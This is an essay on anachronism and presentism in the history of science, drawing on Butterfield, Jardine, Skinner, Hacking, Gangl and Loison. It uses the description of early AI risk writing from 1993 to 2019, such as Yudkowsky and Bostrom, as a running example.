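# Anachronism and presentism in the history of science, and how to describe early AI risk writing

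## What are anachronism and presentism, and why separate them?

Anachronism and presentism are both ways in which the present gets into accounts of the past. An anachronism is something placed in a period where it does not belong. For example, a clock strikes in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, although ancient Rome had no striking clocks. Presentism is broader and includes any use historians make of their own present (its interests, concepts, knowledge or standards) when they write about an earlier time.

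Historians often treat anachronism and presentism as the same fault. Armitage, a historian at Harvard, describes anachronism as misunderstanding the past by applying standards or interpretations from outside it, and calls presentism a "less polite term" for the same failing. Historians of science are stricter about this than most. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks there is "no surer way to dismiss" a paper or talk in the field than to expose its Whiggish elements. Whig history presents the past as progress towards the present and praises the people who contributed to it.

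Using one word of blame for all of this is too crude, because some uses of the present are harmless and the harmful ones do harm in different ways. For example, someone writing today about the people who first warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity might say, "Early researchers failed to solve alignment because they ignored neural networks." Alignment is the current name for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, and today's leading AI systems are very large ones.

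The question behind the sentence is what these authors thought of neural networks and whether it mattered. People ask this now because neural networks became the dominant approach to AI. This is a present-centred question, one that a historian asks about the past because of what matters or is known in the present.

The word "alignment" describes early work in later terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem full time, wrote about "Friendly AI" in 2001, and "alignment" spread through this literature only from about 2014. The two terms may refer to the same problem or only to overlapping ones, and using "alignment" in the sentence obscures any difference.

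Using "failed" or "ignored" means judging the authors by later knowledge. Both words imply that the authors should have known better, and the basis for saying so is a series of successes that came after many of them wrote.

Without these three elements, the sentence is an ordinary causal claim that inattention to neural networks kept the early authors from a solution. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on a historian's choice of vocabulary. It also looks weak, since researchers who have worked on little except neural networks for the past decade have not solved the problem either. A critic who dismissed the whole sentence as "presentist" would miss this weakness.

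### The basic terms

Conceptual anachronism is describing past people or works with concepts they did not have. Standard examples from the history of science are Aristotle's "biology" and medieval "bubonic plague". Neither is obviously a mistake, since Aristotle did study animals, and the plague killed people in 1348 whether or not anyone then had the modern concept of it. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, calls it causal anachronism to claim something about a period that could not have been true then. A historian who wrote that physicians in 1348 were trying to kill the plague bacterium would commit this kind, because nobody identified the bacterium until 1894. Shakespeare's clock is another example.

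Actors' categories are the concepts that the people under study used themselves. In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned with unusual vigour. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that air free of it could absorb a great deal. "Dephlogisticated air" is an actor's category, and "oxygen" is the later term from Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory. A plaque outside Mill Hill Chapel in Leeds, where Priestley was minister, calls him the "discoverer of oxygen". Chang remarks that both men might object to this, Lavoisier because he would have claimed the discovery for himself and Priestley because he would have denied discovering any such thing.

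Sociologists distinguish actors' categories, which belong to the people being studied, from analysts' categories, which the investigator supplies. In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins gives a case from his own work on the physicist Joseph Weber, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves other physicists came to reject. Collins learned the physicists' arguments and reproduced most of them, but he explained the end of the dispute in a way they did not accept. Richard Garwin, Weber's most influential critic, told him that science advances through better instruments and published results, not through gossip or guessing what the other side is thinking. Collins replied that Garwin did not understand his own world. Collins admits that he had made this move for years without noticing it, and that he cannot fully justify it.

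The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the related terms "emic" and "etic" in 1954 from "phonemic" and "phonetic" (Mostowlansky and Rota 2020, *Emic and etic*). Phonetics classifies the sounds of all languages on one scheme, while phonemics works out which differences in sound matter to the speakers of a single language. Similarly, an emic description takes the standpoint of the people studied, and an etic description takes the investigator's. "Emic" is a little broader than "in actors' categories", because Pike included distinctions that people make without being aware of them. The anthropologist Marvin Harris later used "etic" to mean the objective findings of a science of culture, whereas Pike thought that an investigator's scheme was itself only the emic view of a scientific community. This report uses the terms in Pike's sense, so calling a description etic does not imply that it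 is true.

Greek astronomy shows the difference, and also what happens when a writer mixes the standpoints. The Greek word *planētēs* meant a wandering star, a body that moves against the background of the fixed stars. On an emic description the sun was plainly one of these. On an etic description the sun is a star, and its apparent wandering comes from the motion of the Earth. *Neither/nor*, an article on conceptual and experiential knowledge, takes up the statement that the Greeks wrongly believed the sun was a planet. The statement puts the modern concept into Greek mouths and then marks the Greeks down for misapplying it. By their own definition they had classified the sun correctly. (They were wrong about other things, such as what moves around what, but that is another charge and needs its own evidence.)

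Present-based evaluation means judging a past claim, argument or author by later knowledge or standards. *In Defense of Presentism* (Hull, 1979) cites the historian Stephen Brush as saying that early historians of science rated scientists by how much they had contributed to modern theories. A scientist who reasoned well from the evidence of his day would rate poorly by this measure if his theory was later rejected.

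### Why the three come apart

A historian can ask a question because of present concerns, describe the past in later terms, or judge it by present standards, and can do any one of these without the others. A historian who writes "Priestley was wrong about phlogiston" judges him by later chemistry but uses Priestley's own concept, so the statement contains no conceptual anachronism. One who writes "The gas in Priestley's vessel was mostly oxygen" uses a concept Priestley lacked but passes no judgement on him. And because neural networks matter now, a historian may ask what AI authors wrote about them in 2001, then answer in the vocabulary of 2001 without praising or blaming anyone.

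They also call for different checks. For a question, one checks what the historian has left out. For a description, one checks whether the later term implies beliefs that the author did not hold. For an evaluation, one has to decide whether to judge the truth of the claim or the author's reasoning, since a claim may be false even though its author had good reasons for it.

In practice, one of the three often leads to another, as the case of the Greek sun shows, which is a reason to distinguish them explicitly. The threefold division is a reconstruction used here to organise the material. It draws on the work of the historians of science Nick Jardine and Laurent Loison, but neither is known to state it in this form. Loison, for example, distinguishes four common forms of presentism and a fifth that he recommends.

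### How the charge of Whiggishness changed

The confusion goes back to the term "Whig history". The Whigs were the English party that sided with Parliament against the Crown, and Whig historians described England's past as steady progress toward representative government and constitutional liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931, reprinted 1965), Butterfield extended the label to any history that sorts past people into friends and enemies of progress.

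Butterfield's main example was the Reformation. A Whig historian draws a line from Martin Luther to modern religious liberty, and casts the Protestants as fighting for the future and the Catholics for the past. Butterfield answered that both parties were intolerant and that each wanted its own church to rule alone. Liberty came out of the clash between them, in ways neither side intended, and Luther would have been appalled by the result. Butterfield called the line from Luther to the present a "mental trick" that historians come to mistake for a line of causes.

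A modern person asks "How did religious liberty arise?" for modern reasons. Butterfield also observed that the Whig historian tends to read this question as "To whom must we be grateful for our religious liberty?", which assumes that somebody deserves the credit and leads the historian to look for that person. Butterfield accepted the first question as a proper one, but he doubted that anyone was competent to discuss it before explaining why people in the sixteenth century persecuted each other.

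In *Whigs and Stories* (2003), Nick Jardine asked why Butterfield's 1931 polemic had so excited historians of science in the 1970s and 1980s. He could find no historian of science who used "Whig" in Butterfield's sense during the first thirty years after the book appeared. The earliest case he traced was at a conference session in 1961, where the social historian Peter Laslett told historians of science that nobody in the seventeenth century had been doing "science" as a separate activity. Laslett said that collecting whatever later turned out to be right and calling it the history of science was reading history backwards, which he called the Whig interpretation. Henry Guerlac, a historian of science, conceded the danger but defended a "legitimate right to be especially curious" about the early thought that prepared the way for modern science. The exchange already mixed two issues. Laslett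 was attacking the use of later terms to describe the past, and the habit of selecting what proved correct, while Guerlac was defending a present-centred question, so both could have been right.

By the mid-1970s "Whiggish" was a common insult among historians of science. According to Jardine, they now used it mainly against conceptual anachronism, such as references to Aristotle's biology, Descartes's "epistemology", or the "Riemannian geometry" of Girolamo Saccheri, who died in 1733, almost a century before Bernhard Riemann was born. Jardine finds this fault "conspicuous by its absence" from the kinds of present-centredness that Butterfield had denounced. Butterfield was content to speak of ancient and early modern "science", and he never doubted that science makes progress.

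Jardine explains the shift by what each group wanted to escape. Butterfield wrote after academic historians had spent forty years freeing their subject from the teaching of law and the practice of politics, where people searched the past for precedents. Historians of science after the Second World War wanted distance from science teaching and the promotion of science. The celebratory histories they disliked traced modern disciplines back to the Renaissance or antiquity and restated old theories in modern terms, so these historians directed their criticism at the modern terms. Jardine thinks the field lost by this, because serious problems about how to select and explain had shrunk to "quibbles about the proper uses of individual words".

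Jardine calls his own survey of Butterfield's reception among general historians superficial, and he notes that negative claims of this kind are hard to confirm. His reading of Butterfield's 1931 book, that conceptual anachronism hardly figures in it, holds up well, with a small qualification. Butterfield does name anachronism as the simplest of the sins that come from studying the past with one eye on the present. He also warns that Luther stated his principles of freedom in "a world of different connotations", which comes close to the later worry about concepts. But his remedy was to put Luther back among the princes and popes of his day, and he did not ask historians to give up the phrase "religious liberty".

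Anachronism and presentism need different remedies. A historian could describe Yudkowsky's 2001 work using only the vocabulary of 2001 and still write Whig history, by treating him as a hero of progress toward today's AI safety research and his critics as obstacles. A historian could also use the word "alignment" throughout and treat both sides fairly.

### Two uses of the word "anachronism"

Jardine and Loison use different vocabulary, which looks like a disagreement. Jardine holds that historians cannot interpret or explain the past without conceptual anachronism. He objects only to the "vicious" kind, which makes nonsense of what past people did and wrote, and he thinks it is rare in recent professional work. *Post script on Jardine on anachronism (2012)*, a blog commentary on his essays, reports that he offers no single rule for telling good cases from bad, because the answer varies with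 the subject and the style of narrative.

Loison uses "anachronism" only for presentism that goes wrong, and treats presentism itself as a practice that may be legitimate. In the abstract of his seminar talk *Critical presentism*, Loison (2026) writes that present-day science can and must be a major resource for understanding the past, "while taking care to avoid any form of anachronism". If a historian uses modern epidemiology to work out how a medieval plague spread, Jardine can call this a benign anachronism, while Loison would presumably call it sound presentism and not anachronism at all. They may well agree that the historian's method is legitimate and differ only in what they call it.

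In the following sections, "presentism" is a neutral term, and "conceptual anachronism" can be harmless or harmful, as in Jardine's work. In discussions of Loison's views, "anachronism" is a criticism.

### The AI texts and the methods of their time

The texts at issue here date from 1993 to 2019. In order of appearance, the main ones are these:

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
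- 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a design for AI systems whose goals would stay benevolent.
- 2003: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with its much-repeated example of a machine that makes paperclips.
- 2004: In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.
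- 2008: Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* brought the subject to readers who study catastrophes in general.
- 2008: The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that very different goal-seeking systems would share certain tendencies, such as self-protection.
- 2012: Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* dealt with the relation between a system's intelligence and its goals.
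- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the case for concern at book length and reached a wide public.
- 2014: Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out a mathematical research programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.
- 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed accident risks in machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- 2018: Jan Leike and colleagues proposed to learn what users want from their feedback, in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*.
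- 2019: Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization* whether training could produce a system with goals of its own.

Neural networks are older than any of these texts. Frank Rosenblatt described his perceptron, an early network, in 1958. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers, widely known. Neural networks were long one approach to AI among many. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, became the dominant approach after 2012, when a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

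Language models, which learn to predict text, developed in a similar way. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an influential neural language model in 2003, the same year Bostrom published his paperclip example. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current models, in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, a language model further trained to follow instructions, in November 2022.

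"Early" therefore covers authors in quite different positions. Everything on the list up to *The Basic AI Drives* came out before deep learning became dominant. *Superintelligence* appeared two years after the 2012 contest, and the agendas of 2016 to 2019 deal with machine learning directly but predate ChatGPT. It would be a causal anachronism to write as if Omohundro had ignored the evidence of ChatGPT in 2008. Asking why *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a cleaning robot, rather than a program that writes text, as its running example is a present-centred question, but one its authors could have answered at the time.

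## When may a historian use concepts the past did not have?

ChatGPT has a release date, so anyone can check whether an author could have known about it. Concepts are harder to date. People may act on an idea for years before anyone names it, and a name may survive while its meaning changes. Scholars have long worried about this. In his *Ars critica* of 1697, Jean Le Clerc told readers of ancient authors that "our opinions should be as if forgotten", and that they should work out an author's meaning from the author's own words. Historians still disagree about how far to follow this advice. Guicciardini notes in *Anachronism(s) in the history of mathematics* (2021) that some treat anachronism as "almost a moral sin", while others think it unavoidable or even desirable.

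Nick Jardine argues in two papers, *The Uses and Abuses of Anachronism in the History of the Sciences* (2000) and *Etics and emics (not to mention anemics and emetics)* (2004), that historians may describe past deeds in terms that the people who did them did not have. According to one commentator, the 2000 paper is mainly about what belongs to the standpoint of past people, and the 2004 paper is mainly about what an investigator may add from outside it.

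### Categories that nobody wrote down

Historians who want to describe the past from the inside usually look for actors' categories, and count only those that people used explicitly. Jardine thinks this leaves out too much, because a society's members never state many of the things that define it. These things are implicit in the institutions and material circumstances people worked in, and in how they thought and dealt with one another. A category can therefore belong to a past society even if no document contains a word for it. For example, shoppers would still wait in order of arrival and resent anyone who cut in if their language had no word for a queue.

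Jardine uses biology as an example. In his account, it emerged when researchers took up a particular agenda for studying living things, one that combined physiology (how bodies work) with morphology (how they are built), and developed institutions to match, such as laboratories and hands-on teaching. He thinks historians are wrong to date biology by the word, which people started to use for their research around 1800. A researcher could have belonged to this enterprise while calling himself something else, and someone could have used the word early on for a programme that had little to do with it.

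The same reasoning counts against the phrase "Aristotle's biology". Aristotle studied animals, but no such discipline existed in his time. Citing Jardine's 2000 paper, Bouterse says that the concept of a biologist depends so heavily on particular institutions and practices that it would almost certainly mislead readers about classical Greece. A historian who looks for implicit categories can therefore accept some descriptions that a search for words would exclude, but also has a reason to reject others.

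A historian cannot settle such cases by listing what biology requires and finding the first year in which every item is present, because, as Jardine says, the list becomes clear only in the course of the research. Bouterse describes a similar back-and-forth between concepts and sources, using seventeenth-century magic as an example. A historian may begin with the modern contrast between science and magic, and so expect different people to have practised each. If the sources show the same people practising both, the historian has reason to give up the contrast for this period. The modern categories were still useful, even though they did not fit, because they gave the historian an expectation that the sources could correct.

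Jardine traces the preference for explicit categories to an older history of science that studied mainly texts and doctrines. He thinks this preference is poorly suited to the study of institutions. Cultural historians often describe a past institution almost entirely through its members' perceptions, and say surprisingly little about how its building was laid out, who belonged to it or where its money came from. They also tend to look down on the older studies that collected such facts, even though they rely on them.

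### Winch's criterion

If categories can be implicit, a historian could claim to find almost anything in a past society. To prevent this, Jardine borrows a limit from the philosopher Peter Winch, who applied Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas to the social sciences in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). As Jardine states it, a historian's description of a past deed should not be "at odds with the entire range of the significances" that the deed had in its own society.

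This is a mild condition. A strict historian would allow a description of a deed only if it is one of the meanings the deed had in its own society. A more relaxed historian would allow any description compatible with all of those meanings. Jardine's wording rules out a description only if it conflicts with all of them, so one compatible meaning is enough.

Suppose that townspeople in 1348 walk in procession behind a relic to ask God to end the plague. For them it is a prayer, an act of penance and a display of the town's unity. A historian can easily justify calling it a "civic ritual", though the phrase is a modern scholarly one, because it fits the display of unity. Calling it "a demonstration for better sanitation" would be wrong, because that conflicts with everything the procession meant to the people there. "A public-health measure" is harder to judge. The phrase fits the marchers'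 aim of stopping the deaths, but it also suggests a view of disease that they did not share. Whether a historian may use it depends on how broadly one defines "public health".

In borderline cases, Jardine recommends marking the word to show that the category applies only in part. A historian can put it in scare quotes, or add "at a stretch" or "in modern terminology".

Jardine is equally cautious about whole theories. Interest theory, which explains scientists' beliefs by the social interests those beliefs serve, has its roots in the age of political economy, and he sees no reason to expect it to work for earlier science. He is scathing about writers who borrow isolated terms, such as the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's "habitus" (roughly, the ingrained dispositions people acquire from their social position), and scatter them among the actors' own categories. Without the theories they came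 from, he says, these terms "lack the power to analyse or explain anything".

### Later knowledge as a way into past minds

Historians need etic description, the subject of the 2004 paper, to analyse and explain events and make them intelligible to present-day readers. Jardine adds that they also need it to recover the standpoint of the people they study. To understand how people reacted to the Black Death, a historian has to know what they were facing, which modern demography and epidemiology help to reconstruct.

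His astronomical example is the Danish observer Tycho Brahe, who in the 1580s claimed to have detected the parallax of Mars. Parallax is the apparent shift of a body against the stars when it is seen from two places, and it is larger for nearer bodies. The result mattered because Mars sometimes comes closer to the Earth than the sun does in Copernicus's system, but never in Ptolemy's. By modern calculations, the shift is less than half an arcminute even when Mars is at its nearest, and Tycho's best measurements were accurate only to about one arcminute, so he cannot have measured what he reported.

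A historian who knows this can ask where Tycho's result came from. Tycho's own beliefs partly explain it. He accepted an ancient estimate of the sun's distance that was about twenty times too small, so he expected Mars to shift by several arcminutes. The historian uses modern astronomy to find out what was in the sky, without attributing it to Tycho, and then returns to what Tycho believed.

Words that survive with a changed meaning need different treatment. The English "actual" and the French *actuel* are called false friends because they look alike but *actuel* means "current". Jardine finds the same problem between periods. If a historian writes without comment that a man held an office, modern readers will take it to be a salaried job, but the early modern word, like the Latin *officium* behind it, had more to do with the duties of a position. Jardine would still let historians use the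 word, and thinks that spelling out the similarities and differences can give readers "valuable access to past life-worlds".

Jardine also lets historians contradict people about their own motives, for example by saying that somebody who believed he acted on principle acted out of class interest. The historian must then explain why that person misread himself. Collins told Garwin that he misunderstood his own world, so Collins would also have to explain why a physicist in Garwin's position would come to believe that instruments and published results settle disputes, if other things in fact help to settle them. This requirement is useful because it is much easier to accuse a dead author of hidden motives than to explain his self-deception.

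### Why a total ban would fail

Jardine argued in 2003 that a total ban on using knowledge the actors lacked would be "a recipe for historiographical paralysis". Such a ban would avoid all these difficulties, but historians could no longer diagnose the illnesses of past people or compute where the planets stood on a given night.

They would also lose most source criticism, the work of deciding where a document comes from and how far to trust it. In 1440, for example, Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery. In this document a fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire, but its Latin contains words from a later age. Valla could detect the forgery because he knew more than the forger about how Latin had changed.

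Without later concepts, historians would also find it harder to study change. To explain how chemists came to accept oxygen, a historian has to say that they initially had no such concept, and this statement already uses the later concept. The historian also has to know the outcome to pick out the earlier conditions that might explain it.

These arguments rule out a total ban on later concepts, but not a more moderate position. A historian could date manuscripts by modern methods, admit that chemists in 1750 lacked the concept of oxygen, and still refuse to call Aristotle a biologist. Historians need some later concepts, but deciding which ones requires a further test.

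### Is there a line between good and bad anachronism?

The commentator who compared Jardine's two papers objects that they draw no principled line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of later concepts. The objection starts with the man who acted out of class interest. Jardine accepts this explanation in 2004, as long as the historian also explains why the man did not see his own motive. But perhaps nobody at the time understood the action in terms of class interest, in which case Winch's criterion seems to rule out the explanation. If so, the criterion is too strict for Jardine's own purposes.

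The inconsistency is less clear than it looks, because a meaning that nobody at the time recognised need not conflict with the meanings that people did recognise. A landowner may support a grain tariff out of sincere patriotism and also protect his rents by doing so. These descriptions would conflict only if the historian claimed that patriotism had nothing to do with his support. So one can defend the criterion, but the defence depends heavily on the phrase "at odds with", and a criterion this loose will allow most descriptions.

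The commentator then suggests that Jardine may have had an unstated "no-fantasy" condition in mind, under which historians should not say or imply that something existed in the past if it did not. This fits most of Jardine's verdicts. Using the word "office" without explanation implies a kind of salaried job that did not exist, and applying interest theory to too early a period implies economic interests before people had that category. Jardine also rejects explanations of history by natural selection because he finds the analogy "highly dubious", and these too assume a process that may not exist in human culture. The work on Tycho meets the condition because it implies nothing false about what Tycho knew.

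But the commentator finds the no-fantasy condition too weak. Jardine disapproves of the way some historians praised great discoverers for their genius and method but rarely asked how the discoverers saw their own work. Such histories could meet the condition, because every sentence in them could be free of fantasy. Jardine sometimes demands more, as when he calls etic history without emics "empty, if not anemic", but this makes the fault a matter of degree. Even George Sarton, a founder of the discipline whose books are a classic example of the Whiggish style, wrote something about how past scientists lived and thought, and it is unclear how much more of this would have been enough.

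Part of this criticism concerns faults that a rule about concepts cannot prevent. The celebratory histories go wrong in whom they select and praise, and a writer can make those mistakes using only the vocabulary of the period. Jardine himself separated the two issues in 2003, when he wrote that one may be relaxed about conceptual anachronism without being complacent about Whiggishness.

The no-fantasy condition has a more serious gap. It forbids false implications, but it is often hard to know what a sentence implies. "Aristotle was a biologist" may imply that he studied animals or that he belonged to a discipline, and someone has to decide which before the condition can be applied.

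Jardine, who offers no single rule, advises his colleagues to be "less fashion-conscious" and less ready to accept arguments that exclude whole areas of research as anachronistic. (The commentary places this remark on pages 274–5 of the 2000 paper, but that paper ends on page 270. The remark presumably comes from the 2004 paper, which runs from page 261 to page 278.)

### What an author could have meant

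Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, proposed a much stricter rule in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). Under this rule, historians may not say that someone meant or did something if that person could never have come to accept the description as correct. An account of someone's behaviour fails if it depends on "criteria of description and classification not available to the agent" (quoted by Bouterse).

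Skinner criticized historians of ideas who assumed that authors in every century had worked on the same perennial problems. He pointed out that a fourteenth-century pamphleteer who attacked the papacy can hardly have meant to take part in a French constitutional debate four hundred years later. He also used the example of the Levellers, a radical movement of the 1640s that wanted more men to have the vote. A historian who says that they argued for democracy may be thinking of a liberal state with general suffrage and even a welfare system, and may then read this into their pamphlets. Stating whom the Levellers wanted to enfranchise would avoid this risk.

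Read generously, Skinner's rule would allow a historian to say that Aristotle did some modern biology, since a patient teacher could perhaps have explained the subject to him, and he might then have agreed. Skinner rules out this reading by referring to the criteria available to the agent. But Bouterse points out that the rule would then make all sociological and psychological explanations illegitimate, since these use concepts that the people concerned need not have.

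Bouterse concludes that Skinner was really writing about action. For Skinner, an action is by definition more or less consciously intended, so a historian who wants to understand it has to describe it in terms the agent could have had in mind. Bouterse finds that without this assumption, Skinner's essay contains few arguments against conceptual anachronism as such.

This seems right, and it is a reason to apply Skinner's rule only to claims about what people meant or intended. The claim that the Levellers meant to establish a welfare state is false if none of them had any such idea. But the claim that they helped to make later democracy possible is about consequences, so it may use concepts they did not have.

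Scholars still dispute the rule. Skinner published revised versions of his essays on method in *Regarding Method* (2002). *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticizes that book. Skinner also answers the other contributors at the end of Blau's collection *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*.

### Things that depend on having a name

Bouterse assumes that causal anachronism, claiming something that could not have been true at the time, is always a mistake. He argues that a conceptual anachronism becomes a causal one when the thing it describes could not exist until people had the concept of it.

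He takes the mechanism from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Horses would have existed whether or not anyone classified them, but gloves and the category of gloves came into existence together, because people made the things to be gloves. Hacking argues that some kinds of people are "more like gloves than like horses", and he has argued this in detail about multiple personality, child abuse and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

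Hacking calls ADHD an interactive kind because people who receive the diagnosis learn about it, institutions such as clinics treat them accordingly, and their behaviour changes in response. Restless children existed before the diagnosis, but in his view the phenomenon could not have taken its precise present form without it.

Hacking means this as a claim about causes, and it holds for only some categories. Bouterse illustrates the point with ancient Greece. If homosexuality by definition involves a specific social role, then a historian who calls Greek pederasty homosexual implies that Greece had that role, which may be false. If the word refers only to a genetic disposition, Greeks could have had it without any concept of it. Whether the same sentence contains a causal anachronism therefore depends on what the historian means and on what causes the behaviour.

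On most views, electrons, like horses, exist whether or not anyone has a concept of them. Alessandro Volta built the first electric battery in 1800, almost a century before anyone identified the electron, but a historian can still say that electrons carried the current in his wires. Bouterse sees no general reason to keep natural entities out of historical accounts, unless one accepts the view he attributes to the sociologist Bruno Latour, that natural entities also depend on the concepts people have of them.

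"Scientist" is a disputed case. The historian Andrew Cunningham argues that nobody before the modern period could have been one. He compares science to a game, which no one can play without knowing it. Earlier thinkers, he says, knew they were doing natural philosophy, whose main purpose was to know God through nature. The historian Peter Dear objected that natural philosophy did not have to be about God and that nineteenth-century science still could be. Cunningham replied that each activity has essential features without which it would be a different activity.

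Bouterse comments that it does not help to ask which of them is more presentist. They disagree about what "science" means and about what people in the seventeenth century were doing. The charge of presentism can even support opposite conclusions. Adrian Wilson and T. G. Ashplant wrote in 1988 that present-centred historians had read the contrast between science and magic into the seventeenth century. Joseph Agassi, who also wrote against presentism, had complained in 1963 that historians were failing to make that contrast.

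This conclusion is close to the no-fantasy condition, but it also explains how the fantasy arises. Bouterse accepts that deciding whether a category is more like gloves or more like horses requires a theory of the thing, and that the only theories available are present ones, which may be wrong. He thinks historians can accept this limitation because research on the past sometimes corrects the theories, as it did with science and magic.

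### Anachronisms by purpose

The philosopher of history Georg Gangl sorts anachronisms by what historians use them for. He presented the scheme in *The essential tension* (2021) and applied it in *History Now! On Presentism and a Strange Online Debate in American Historiography* (2022). That debate began when James Sweet, then president of the American Historical Association, urged historians to interpret the past "within the worlds of our historical actors".

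Pragmatic anachronisms help historians communicate. They write about Sumer in modern languages, for instance. Evidentiary anachronisms are new methods that get more out of old evidence. Ancient DNA from bones reveals who was related to whom, and computer programs find patterns across more texts than any scholar could read. Interpretative anachronisms describe past events in ways that people at the time could not have.

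Gangl takes his example of the interpretative kind from the philosopher Arthur Danto. It would have made no sense to announce at Newton's birth in 1642 that a universal genius had been born, but a history of physics may well say so. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements that describe an earlier event by referring to a later one. "The author of the *Principia* was born in 1642" is true, although the book did not appear until 1687. Strictly speaking, this is not a conceptual anachronism, because people in 1642 knew what an author was and lacked only knowledge of the future.

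Ahlskog argues that history needs both the agent's perspective and retrospective description, but that the agent's perspective comes first in the order of knowledge. On this view, a historian cannot replace an account of what Newton thought he was doing with an account of what came of it. Gangl could accept this, but he objects to Sweet that much of history does not concern anyone's thoughts. Economic historians reconstruct material conditions that nobody at the time could have thought about meaningfully, and the emergence of capitalism took far longer than a human life.

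Gangl considers an anachronism vicious when someone misapplies a modern category and ignores the evidence against it or the lack of evidence for it, perhaps to support a present-day political identity. Historians have to check for this case by case.

The scheme quickly disposes of some weak objections, such as rejecting ancient DNA evidence because the dead knew nothing of genetics. But most real disputes are about interpretation, and there the word "misapplies" describes the fault without giving a way to detect it. The divisions are also less firm than they seem. A historian who translates *officium* as "office" to help the reader may also mislead the reader about what the position was. Gangl grants that pragmatic anachronisms need care.

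Gangl holds that anachronisms create no special problem for historical knowledge. This is plausible to the extent that historians can check a statement that uses a later concept against the evidence, like any other statement, but they first have to know exactly what it claims.

### A working test

Three questions, drawn from these proposals, help to establish what a sentence with a later concept claims:

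1. Does the sentence attribute the concept to the author? If it reports what somebody believed, meant or intended, Skinner's restriction applies, and the writer needs evidence that the person had the concept, whether in words or in practice.
2. Does the thing described depend on people having the concept? If it does, and they lacked the concept, the sentence is a causal anachronism even if it attributes nothing to anyone.
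3. Does the writer state the difference in meaning? If the later term means something different from the earlier one, and the difference affects the point, the writer should say so.

The questions apply to "alignment" in an account of a text from 2001 just as they do to older cases such as these:

| Sentence | Does it attribute the concept? | Does the thing depend on the concept? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
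| Electrons carried the current in Volta's wires. | No | No | None needed |
| The Levellers wanted democracy. | Yes | Yes, if the word includes modern institutions | Say whom they wanted to have the vote |
| Aristotle was a biologist. | Only if it means that he saw himself as one | Yes, if biology is a discipline | Write that he studied animals |
| He held an office at court. | Yes, if it reports how people at court saw him | Yes, because an office exists only where people recognise it | Explain what the office involved |

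It is often hard to notice when a statement attributes a modern concept to people in the past. The statement that the Greeks wrongly believed the sun was a planet, for example, assumes that they meant what we mean by "planet". Verbs such as "overlooked" and "rejected" need particular care, because a person can reject an idea only after encountering it in some form.

How much a writer should say about changes in a concept's meaning depends on the argument. A historian who mentions the copper in Volta's battery need not explain how the concept of copper has changed since 1800, unless the argument is about what Volta thought copper was.

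## Which forms of presentism does Loison distinguish, and how does each go wrong?

Even a historian who never misuses a modern word may rely on later science to diagnose an old disease or to say where an old theory fell short. In *Forms of Presentism in the History of Science* (2016), Loison sorted such uses into four kinds. He thinks historians can now take some presentism for granted and need only ask how to use it.

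Becerra Batán (2021), in *Between Reception and Reflection*, summarises Loison's four forms of presentism: empirical, descriptive, causal-narrative and normative. She relates all four to the work of Guillermo Boido, an Argentine historian of science who called his own position "non-presentist" and thought presentism should be rejected completely. Yet he and his co-author Eduardo Flichman said they would look for past theories of mechanics by their own definition of "mechanics", whether or not people at the time had the word. Becerra Batán thinks Boido refused the presentist label because he did not sufficiently distinguish presentism from Whiggism.

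### Empirical presentism

In empirical presentism, a historian uses current science to work out what past scientists were observing when they built their explanations. For example, the surgeon Guy de Chauliac was in Avignon when the plague arrived in 1348 and described two kinds of illness. One caused fever and spitting of blood and killed within three days, while the other caused swellings in the armpits and groin and killed within five. He thought the first was especially contagious, and attributed the whole epidemic to a conjunction of Saturn, Jupiter and Mars in 1345.

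Modern medicine distinguishes pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs and spreads by coughing, from bubonic plague, which people mostly catch from flea bites. A historian who knows this can see that Chauliac observed well and that the difference in contagion he reported was probably real, even though his astrology did not explain it. David Armitage also uses the cause of plague as an example of empirical presentism, in a passage that Boston 1775's *More than ever, historians must write to the present* (2023) quotes.

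Becerra Batán reports three misuses of presentism from Loison's paper, but none for this form. It can still go wrong, because the historian's science may be mistaken, or what it describes may have changed since the period being studied. Many twentieth-century historians based their picture of plague on outbreaks in India around 1900, where rats died in large numbers and the disease spread slowly. Medieval chronicles describe a much faster epidemic and seldom mention dead rats. In 2002 the historian Samuel Cohn concluded that the Black Death must have been a different disease. Geneticists later recovered DNA of the plague bacterium from fourteenth-century graves, so Cohn was wrong about the cause. But he was right that the chronicles did not fit the Indian pattern, which other historians had trusted over their sources.

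### Descriptive presentism

In descriptive presentism, a historian restates a past explanation in terms that present-day readers can understand. According to Chang, Loison bases this form on the need to communicate. Chang adds that a historian who managed to think and talk like Aristotle would help no one, because other historians would have to explain what this person was saying.

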